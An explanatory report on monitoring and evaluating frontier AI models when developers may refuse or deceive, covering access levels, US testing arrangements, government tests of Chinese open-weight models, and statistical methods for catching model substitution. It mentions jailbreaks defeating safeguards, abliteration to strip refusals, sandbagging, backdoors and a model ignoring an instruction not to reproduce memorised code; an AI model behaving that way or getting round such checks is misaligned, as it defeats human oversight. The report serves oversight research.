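# Monitoring and evaluating AI models whether or not their developers cooperate: design options and their limits

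## What oversight needs to know, and how a developer can withhold it

Evaluating an AI model means testing it to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Monitoring means watching the model and the company that runs it afterwards. Both matter most for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, because new dangers, such as help with breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons, are likely to appear in these models first. A model's developer is the company that trains it and controls it before release. The developer usually keeps the weights (the numbers learned in training, which together with the code make up the model) to itself, and outsiders send inputs and receive outputs through an interface called an API.

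Governments and independent testers therefore learn most of what they know about an unreleased model from what its developer agrees to show them. Developers have agreed to show them a lot, partly because outsiders find flaws that the developers' own staff missed. But a developer stands to lose from a bad result, and it also helps set the terms of the test. A government that relies on this cooperation has few alternatives if the developer changes its mind, misleads the testers or is in another country.

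### What an overseer wants to know

Most obviously, overseers need to know what a model can do, for example whether it could help a novice make a pathogen, or find and exploit a flaw in a power company's software. Finding out requires elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. Poor elicitation produces false negatives, in which testers report that a dangerous capability is absent when they have only failed to find it.

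Overseers need to assess a model's safeguards separately from its capabilities. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A model that refuses to write an exploit may be unable to write one, or it may be able to but trained to refuse. In the second case, the refusal offers little protection once somebody finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards.

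Overseers also need to know what a model does when nobody is supervising it. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance with a usable definition of a "control incident". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the term means an incident in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in its input falls outside the definition, because somebody instructed it. An overseer would want to know about both control incidents and near-misses, which the agencies categorize separately. Either may leave no trace outside the developer's logs if it happens during training.

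Security concerns whether a thief, or the model itself, could copy the weights off the developer's systems. The last item is internal deployment, the developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. The American government's testers have already examined some models that the public has never seen. Overseers can partly establish capabilities and safeguards by prompting a public service, but this will not show them who inside the company can access the weights or what work an unreleased model is doing there.

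### Five ways to withhold it

The simplest way for a developer to withhold information is to refuse access before release, so that testers have to wait for the commercial product. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) puts this at the bottom of its access scale and identifies three problems: the product's guardrails hide what the underlying model can do, query limits keep samples small, and testers discover any danger only after the public already has the model.

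Delay looks more like cooperation than refusal does. Suppose a developer agrees in principle to testing, spends two months on the confidentiality agreement and hands over the model three days before launch. The testers' report then arrives after the launch decision it should have informed. The developer may have a reasonable excuse, since a model can change a lot in its last weeks of development, and testers who start early may examine a different version from the one released.

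Even companies that cooperate with evaluators often restrict the access they give. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On that schedule, testers can run existing tests but have little time to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

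A developer's deception can range from selective reporting to fabrication. It could publish only the scores it obtained with safeguards switched on, or only the best of many runs. It could also give testers a different model from the one its users receive, which is called model substitution. Even an honest statement can be impossible to check. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, once obtained an attestation from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Nothing suggests that the attestation was false, but METR could not tell from the attestation alone whether it was true.

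A developer can also be outside the overseer's jurisdiction. Z.ai, a company based in China, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, and American government testers assessed it. If Z.ai had kept the weights private, the testers would have had little to work with beyond whatever service the company chose to offer. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a foreign developer that hands a model to an American intelligence agency may face sovereignty and security objections at home, so a refusal need not reflect ill will.

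An overseer notices refusal at once, and can measure delay and stingy terms against a norm such as the 20 days. To catch deception, the overseer needs a source of information that the developer does not control.

### Levels of access

"Access" can mean very different things, so a developer can truthfully claim to have given it while giving very little. Signatories to the EU Code promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without a concrete definition. Charnock and colleagues tried to define appropriate access by separating access to the model, information about it and time to work on it, and combining these into three levels, each including the one before.

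| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Term in the Code, on the authors' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; versions from different points in training; a version without harmlessness training; the written-out reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt; topics included in and excluded from the training data; design and performance of safeguards; assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "best practice" |
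| AL2 | Further training on the tester's own data; control over sampling; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Tool configurations and settings; how the developer ran its internal tests | At least 20 business days | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; further training towards any objective; the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; staff access rules | More than 20 business days | "more innovative" |

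AL1 is black-box access, meaning testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. Access to a version without harmlessness training helps them distinguish inability from refusal, and the model's written-out reasoning often shows whether a poor score was due to a refusal. The weakness of black-box access is that testers can miss rare answers because they see only a sample. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who draws 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999^1,000).

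At AL2 the tester can read the log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. The tester can multiply the probabilities of each piece of the dangerous answer to calculate how likely the model is to give it, without waiting for it to appear. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's data, can bring back behaviour that safety training had only suppressed, and so gives a better estimate of the worst the model could do in hostile hands.

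AL3 is white-box access, which lets evaluators inspect a model's internal computations. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes, and gradients measure how its output would shift if those values or the weights changed. Using these on open models, researchers have found harmful behaviours that questioning missed, and signs of sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box work on a closed model, so its value at the frontier is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. Their matching of access levels to the Code's terms is also their own interpretation, and they concede that others may read the Code differently.

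More of one kind of access does not make up for less of another. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific input triggers, is very hard to find by questioning the model, even for a tester who has the whole training set. Similarly, a team with only four days to test a model can make little use of deep access.

Developers do have reason to be cautious. Outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and leaked notes on how to defeat its filters would help an attacker. The usual remedy is to let testers run white-box tools through an API, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers. This addresses theft, but a developer could still deceive testers, who have to trust that the API is serving the right model.

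Employee-like access goes beyond all three levels. It gives outsiders access to models, systems, documents and staff comparable to what the developer's own researchers have. Charnock and colleagues designed their levels for dangerous-capability tests, so the levels are less suited to checking internal deployment. At AL3, a tester can read the rules on which employees may use a model, but finding out whether anyone follows them requires being there. This is the argument for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for a period.

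### The voluntary baseline in the United States

The federal body that tests frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It gets access to models through agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. In its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards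 reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

A developer that refuses to cooperate with CAISI faces few consequences. NIST's current description of the center's role, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes establishing "voluntary agreements" with industry. Without an agreement, CAISI can test the product once it is on sale, as anyone else can.

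President Trump added a second channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which the NSA's director uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners", whom government and developer choose together. The 30 days are counted from the handover to partners, which may come well before the public launch, though press summaries tend to say only "30 days before release". If a company keeps a model entirely for itself, there is no handover to count from. And since the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model with worrying skills in biology alone would not qualify.

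Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading any of this as mandatory licensing or preclearance. The legal forum Just Security observed that a binding scheme would need a basis in existing statute or a new act of Congress. A developer can therefore refuse without penalty. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, written for the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues expect milder consequences, since a company that stays out may lose ground in competing for government contracts, early federal cybersecurity resources and "trusted partner" status.

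Events that same month cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which took them off the public market. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and a broad launch had to wait for approval in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, treats the sequence as coercion, with the action against Anthropic serving as an example to other developers. The Center is an advocacy organisation and a critic of the administration, but the timing supports its reading, and OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026).

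Still, the episode is weak evidence that refusing access brings punishment. Anthropic had been in an agreement with CAISI since 2024 and had publicly welcomed the order. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the directive to concern over sensitive technology and a dispute about a possible jailbreak. The June episode did show that the government could restrict a model's market by other legal means, and developers will have noticed.

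Little of this is public. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis.) The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies take part, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any developer has refused.

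Developers still have no duty to comply with the request, and some changes since October have weakened the center that makes it. An Associated Press story of 8 November, available as Head Topics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, describes a center with no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The public may therefore learn nothing even when a developer consents. On 3 December, signatories of a separate White House accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal-control standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers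 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments are also voluntary, and the companies themselves will hire the auditor.

### Leverage without consent, and three tests for it

An overseer who cannot count on the developer's consent can get information in other ways. The cheapest is public access, since anyone can buy access to a released service or download open weights. The law can also compel a developer to answer, under threat of a fine or worse. Suppliers, chiefly cloud companies and chip makers, hold records about their customers, and a government can place duties on them instead. Large data centres leave physical traces, since they draw power and show up on satellite images. Insiders see what the company does not publish, and victims of an incident hold evidence that the company never had. A government can also use market pressure, making refusal expensive by tying sales, contracts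 or hosting to disclosure. Most of these routes replace the developer's consent with cooperation from someone else, such as a court, a cloud provider or a frightened employee, and that cooperation can fail too.

Three tests help to compare them.

- **Refusal.** Does useful information still arrive if the developer does nothing, or does saying no cost the developer more than complying?
- **Deception.** If the developer supplies something false or selective, does the overseer have a means of finding out?
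- **Reach.** Does the mechanism still work when the developer, its staff and its servers are all abroad?

CAISI's agreements do not work when a developer refuses to take part, and they offer nothing against a foreign company that declines to sign. They work somewhat better against deception, because testers who receive a model with its safeguards removed can check the developer's claims themselves, though the developer still chooses which version to send. The executive order puts an uncertain amount of informal pressure on domestic developers and probably repels foreign developers more than it attracts them. GLM-5.2 shows how uneven a mechanism's results can be. CAISI could test the model whatever Z.ai thought of the exercise, because the weights were published, but it will not be able to test the successor if Z.ai decides not to publish those weights.

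## Testing a model through downloaded weights and public services

Once a developer has published a model's weights, testers can download them and run the model on machines they control, without the developer's help. If the developer only sells access to the model as a service, testers can open an account like any other customer. CAISI has been testing Chinese models since 2025, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow step by step.

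### From download to published score

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It avoided Z.ai's API and other companies' hosted versions, and warned that tests through those services might give different results, especially tests of safeguards. A hosted service is quicker to start using and needs no special hardware, but whoever runs it sees every prompt, chooses the filters and could swap in a different model.

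Next, the testers have to configure the model as its developer intended. They choose the numerical precision, how much text the model can take in, how random its answers are and how long it may reason, and a mistake in any of these can make a capable model look weak. CAISI ran a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users, and otherwise followed Z.ai's recommended settings. It then ran two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for which Z.ai had published scores, one in science and one in mathematics, and got matching results. This check uses published scores and doesn't require the developer's help. It works less well if the developer exaggerated, because testers who found a mismatch wouldn't know whether their set-up or the developer's claim was wrong.

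Renting the model from a hosting company makes configuration harder to control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli firm A Security had to restrict DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to a single hosting route after many requests were automatically rerouted in earlier runs through another provider.

Elicitation takes the most work. For tasks that need many steps, CAISI ran each model in the same agent, a program that lets the model use tools and act on the results. Each model had a fixed budget of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. The budget for each hacking challenge was a million weighted tokens, with output tokens counted in full and input tokens given less weight. Small choices mattered too. Z.ai recommends a short prompt for mathematics that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, and GLM-5.2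 scored 5–10% lower without it.

The testers then run the same tasks on reference models, because a score means little without a comparison. For its capability tests, CAISI used non-public versions of the American models with their outer filters switched off. The comparison therefore depends on help from OpenAI and Anthropic, even though the test needs nothing from Z.ai. Without that help, refusals would lower the American models' scores, and Chinese models would look closer to the frontier than they are.

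CAISI publishes the scores with margins of error. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark that tests whether models can build attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 ± 1.1. To combine benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and CAISI rescales ability so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

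These margins do not cover every source of variation. About two weeks after the date on the GLM-5.2 report, a joint British and American report gave the same model 24% on the same benchmark, without explaining why the scores differed. The two teams may have set up the model or the tasks slightly differently.

### The evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's first large test of this kind compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST announced the results on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's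 service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, so it did not need DeepSeek's participation.

The announcement also quoted the Commerce Secretary declaring that "American AI dominates", which a neutral laboratory would not do when presenting its findings. The results may still be accurate, and others can download the same weights and repeat the tests that used public benchmarks, though not those that used CAISI's private ones.

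In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had released that month. The model solved 40.0% of tasks on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, but scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark. In CAISI's censorship test, the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the effect. CAISI did not state how it accessed the model or whether Moonshot took part, but it referred readers to the DeepSeek report for its methods, which suggests that CAISI again ran the weights itself.

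CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best evidence that independent testing adds something to a developer's own results. CAISI ran the model on rented servers in April and published its findings on 1 May, and it did not mention any help from DeepSeek. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's nine benchmarks in five domains, it performed like GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

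V4 Pro fell furthest behind on benchmarks that DeepSeek's report had left out. The gap was widest on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hacking challenges, where V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, they were 90% and 96%. DeepSeek may have picked flattering benchmarks, or its training data may have included public questions, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. CAISI had less room to pick benchmarks selectively because it had committed to its list in advance. On CAISI's combined scale, V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. By the formula above, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks of a difficulty at which V4 Pro succeeds half the time.

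The test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is harder to classify. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the weights were public. About their access, they said only that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They may have bought access as ordinary customers, or Moonshot may have arranged it. Until they or Moonshot explain, the case is weak evidence that governments can test a model before its weights are released if the developer objects.

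Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The institutes also used "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

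Many testers can examine a model once its weights are public, as happened with GLM-5.3, which followed in August. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing model and has an interest in showing that open-weight rivals are unsafe. But the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October and found the model more than twice as capable at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超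 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### Four months behind, or eight

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, while CAISI puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind. The two figures mostly measure different things. CAISI weighted cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally, so cyber counted for a fifth of the result, and it estimated V4 Pro's score on the only cyber benchmark from a subset of the tasks. UK AISI tested only cyber capabilities, and its headline range is for GLM-5.2, a newer and stronger model.

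| Tester | Model | Tasks | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall capabilities | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
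| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Both institutes found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Most of the remaining spread comes from the type of task. Open-weight models do better on short, self-contained problems than on long attacks that require them to sustain a plan over many steps. UK AISI regards its simulated networks as the weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and it cannot tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence.

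The estimated lag also depends on the choice of comparison models. It is the time since the release of the American model that performed about as well, and those releases can be months apart. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a slightly lower score can add three months to the estimate. CAISI's eight-month figure also counts only publicly released models, so the lag behind what American companies had in-house was probably longer.

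Later estimates of the lag still differ, and an estimate quoted without the tasks it covers leaves out most of the information. The Straits Times reported that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the same model 6 to 7 months behind on a combined cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. In A Security's November test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in purpose-built web applications, more per run than any of the five Google, xAI and OpenAI models tested. But A Security ran the models inside its own four-agent system and included none of Anthropic's.

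### What a tester can do with the weights

A tester who has downloaded a model's weights has white-box access without having to ask the developer, and some of UK AISI's safety research depends on such access. The download does not include the developer's training data, internal test reports or rules on which employees may use the next model.

Testers with the weights can also fine-tune the model, but CAISI has not done so in its published work. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten exploit-building tasks that were not framed as malicious. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it measured only what prompting could achieve. Someone with the weights can also remove the model's tendency to refuse, a technique called abliteration.

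An underrated advantage of running downloaded weights is that the tester's questions stay private. When a tester sends questions to a developer's API, the developer gets a copy and could train its next model on them. The developer could also recognise the tester's account and treat it differently. CAISI can reuse a private benchmark such as PortBench on its own servers without showing it to the companies it tests, and a government can ask questions too sensitive to send to a foreign company.

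Downloaded weights also stay the same, so a second team can run the same files years later. A company can update or withdraw a service overnight, and then nobody can check last month's result. Answers from the weights will still vary if the settings include some randomness, but both teams can be sure they are studying the same model. The developer may, however, serve a different model to its own customers.

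Testing a model this way takes a lot of hardware. According to Moonshot, as reported by TechInformed, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At 8 bits each, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so a tester needs at least 20 of them to load the model, and in practice three servers of eight chips each to leave room for the text the model is processing. With the newer B300, which holds 288 gigabytes, two eight-chip servers are enough. Storing the weights in 4 bits halves the memory but may reduce accuracy somewhat. Fine-tuning every weight takes far more memory. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 45 terabytes in total, which requires more than 300 H200s. Less demanding methods train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged.

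A government institute or a large company can rent that much, but most university groups would struggle with full fine-tuning at this size. Running tests on a hosted copy costs much less. UK AISI estimated $46 for one attempt at its simulated network with GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6.

### Late, incomplete and blind to unreleased models

The biggest weakness of testing from public weights is that it can start only after the model is released. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after that model's release and published its Kimi K2 Thinking results 36 days after that model came out. By then, anyone could have downloaded the weights. UK AISI points out that a developer that publishes weights permanently gives up the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses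 already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track.

Some developers leave a gap between announcing a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A government that can use the service during such a gap could warn the developer or the public before the release becomes irreversible. But the developer decides whether to leave a gap, and it can ignore the warning. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after the institutes had reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. For now these tests are more useful to defenders, who learn roughly how long they have before attackers can freely download models with abilities that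 only closed models have today.

UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did no elicitation work specific to them, and an attacker with one target and plenty of time may do better. Scores can also be too high. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, so a test that checked only whether the answer was right would have overstated the skill it had shown. The House committee also warned that Chinese models can behave in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

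Outsiders also cannot work out from the weights how a developer made the model. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had trained it on answers from Anthropic's Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. This explanation fits the scores, and an American official has accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models in this way, but confirming it would require Moonshot's training records.

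Outsiders cannot use these methods to test models that a developer has not released. Many Chinese developers also withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Someone who watches only for new downloads would have trouble telling a delay caused by limited access to chips from a decision to keep a stronger model in-house. Z.ai, for example, postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

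## What outside tests can and cannot establish

Testers who reach a model through downloaded weights or a public account can prove that it has a capability by getting it to perform the task. A model that builds a working attack on a browser flaw, for example, has that capability even if it fails later tests. A failed test does not prove that the model lacks the capability, because the testers may have elicited it poorly.

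Successes still need some checking. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question or reproduce a solution from its training data, as Irregular found GLM-5.3 doing. Testers can deal with most of this by writing new tasks and running the attack to see whether it works. Failures are harder to interpret. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without added assumptions. With the right assumptions, a run of failures puts an upper limit on how common a behaviour can be.

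### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose that each trial is independent of the others and has the same small chance p of producing the behaviour. The chance of seeing nothing in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A tester who doesn't see the behaviour in 1,000 trials can exclude rates above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence. Excluding rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. If the behaviour occurs once in those 30,000 trials, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 6,300.

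A rate of 1 in 10,000 can still matter. On a service that answers 10 million requests a day, it means 1,000 cases a day.

Testers can afford to ask 30,000 short questions, but not to run 30,000 long tasks. UK AISI's simulated network attacks with GLM-5.2 cost $46 each, so 30,000 would cost about $1.4 million. In practice, testers make a handful of attempts. Kimi K3 failed nine of its ten network attacks. Even if it had failed all ten, the testers could have excluded only success rates above 26% (at n = 10, the exact formula gives a slightly lower limit than 3/n).

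The assumptions matter as much as the number of trials. A tester who asks 300 questions 100 times each has 30,000 answers but only 300 independent questions, and can say little about questions that nobody asked. The trials also have to resemble the use the tester is worried about. Attackers search for a prompt that works instead of picking prompts at random, and they could find a jailbreak that succeeds every time but appears in none of the tester's 30,000 trials.

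### Comparing an identified account with ordinary ones

This counting does not help against model substitution. Hosting companies may substitute a cheaper model to save money. A developer under investigation could try to appear safer by serving a cautious version to the regulator's account and the usual version to everyone else.

An auditor who sees only the first account cannot catch this. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof for a company that must meet a fairness standard. The company knows the auditor's questions and how the auditor will score the answers, so it can supply answers that pass. The auditor cannot tell these answers from those of a fair model, and asking more questions through the same interface doesn't help.

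The remedy is a second source that the company cannot tailor to the auditor, such as the interface its users see. During the 2024 European elections, researchers compared TikTok's official data service with its public interface and found discrepancies. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated the method on a small model that predicts whether people earn over $50,000. The simulated company changed 32% of the negative decisions about women to positive ones, which was enough to satisfy an auditor with only one source. An auditor who checked 127 of 750 queries against the public version caught the manipulation 70% of the time, despite guessing each person's gender from a first name.

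An auditor who compares two sources has to know how often they would disagree if the company were honest. The company must not supply this figure, because it could overstate the normal rate of disagreement to hide its manipulation.

For a language model, the tester can compare an openly identified account with ordinary accounts that have separate payment details and network addresses. Each prompt goes to both kinds of account, in random order, over the same days and with the same settings. Graders then mark each answer as a refusal or not without knowing which account it came from. The number of prompts needed for each group is approximately

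n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of catching a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. Suppose the model refuses the identified tester 30% of the time and ordinary users 20% of the time. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 prompts per group. If the rates are 30% and 28%, it gives 7.84 × 0.4116 / 0.0004, or about 8,100.

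So a small university team could detect crude favouritism in a day, but only the most patient testers could detect a small change that a careful developer had tried to hide. A small overall change can also conceal a large one on a single subject, which is why a regulator worried about pathogens should compare refusals to questions about pathogens separately, and not average them with thousands of questions on other subjects.

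A difference between accounts does not prove deceit, because the accounts may be in different countries or on different price plans, or the developer may be trying out an update on some of its users. Testers can first compare two ordinary accounts to see how much variation to expect. The developer can also try to detect the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that recognises well-known benchmark questions and sends only those to the genuine model. New prompts help until the provider finds them in its logs, but EU regulators can demand that a developer disable logging while they test.

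### Comparing whole answers

Refusal rates discard most of what an answer contains. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a general test that uses the text itself. It starts with two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from a source the tester trusts and one from the service in question. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is

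average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the same model wrote everything, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, and the result should be near zero. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate each time. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, it counts as a difference.

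This test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as compressing the weights or watermarking the text, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source. It always detected the replacement of one model with another, except when both were Llama models, where it succeeded about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 of them as different from Meta's published weights, and each check cost less than a dollar. The output of some services differed more from that of Meta's weights than an entirely different model's would have, although a bug in the hosting company's software could explain this.

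Gao and colleagues used published weights as their trusted source, but the method needs only two sets of answers. They suggest comparing a service's current answers with its earlier ones. A tester could also compare the answers given to an identified account with those given to an ordinary one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, applied the test to closed models, using the official service as the reference. One reseller's GPT-5 gave detectably different answers on science and mathematics questions. The study warns that a pass does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers collected.

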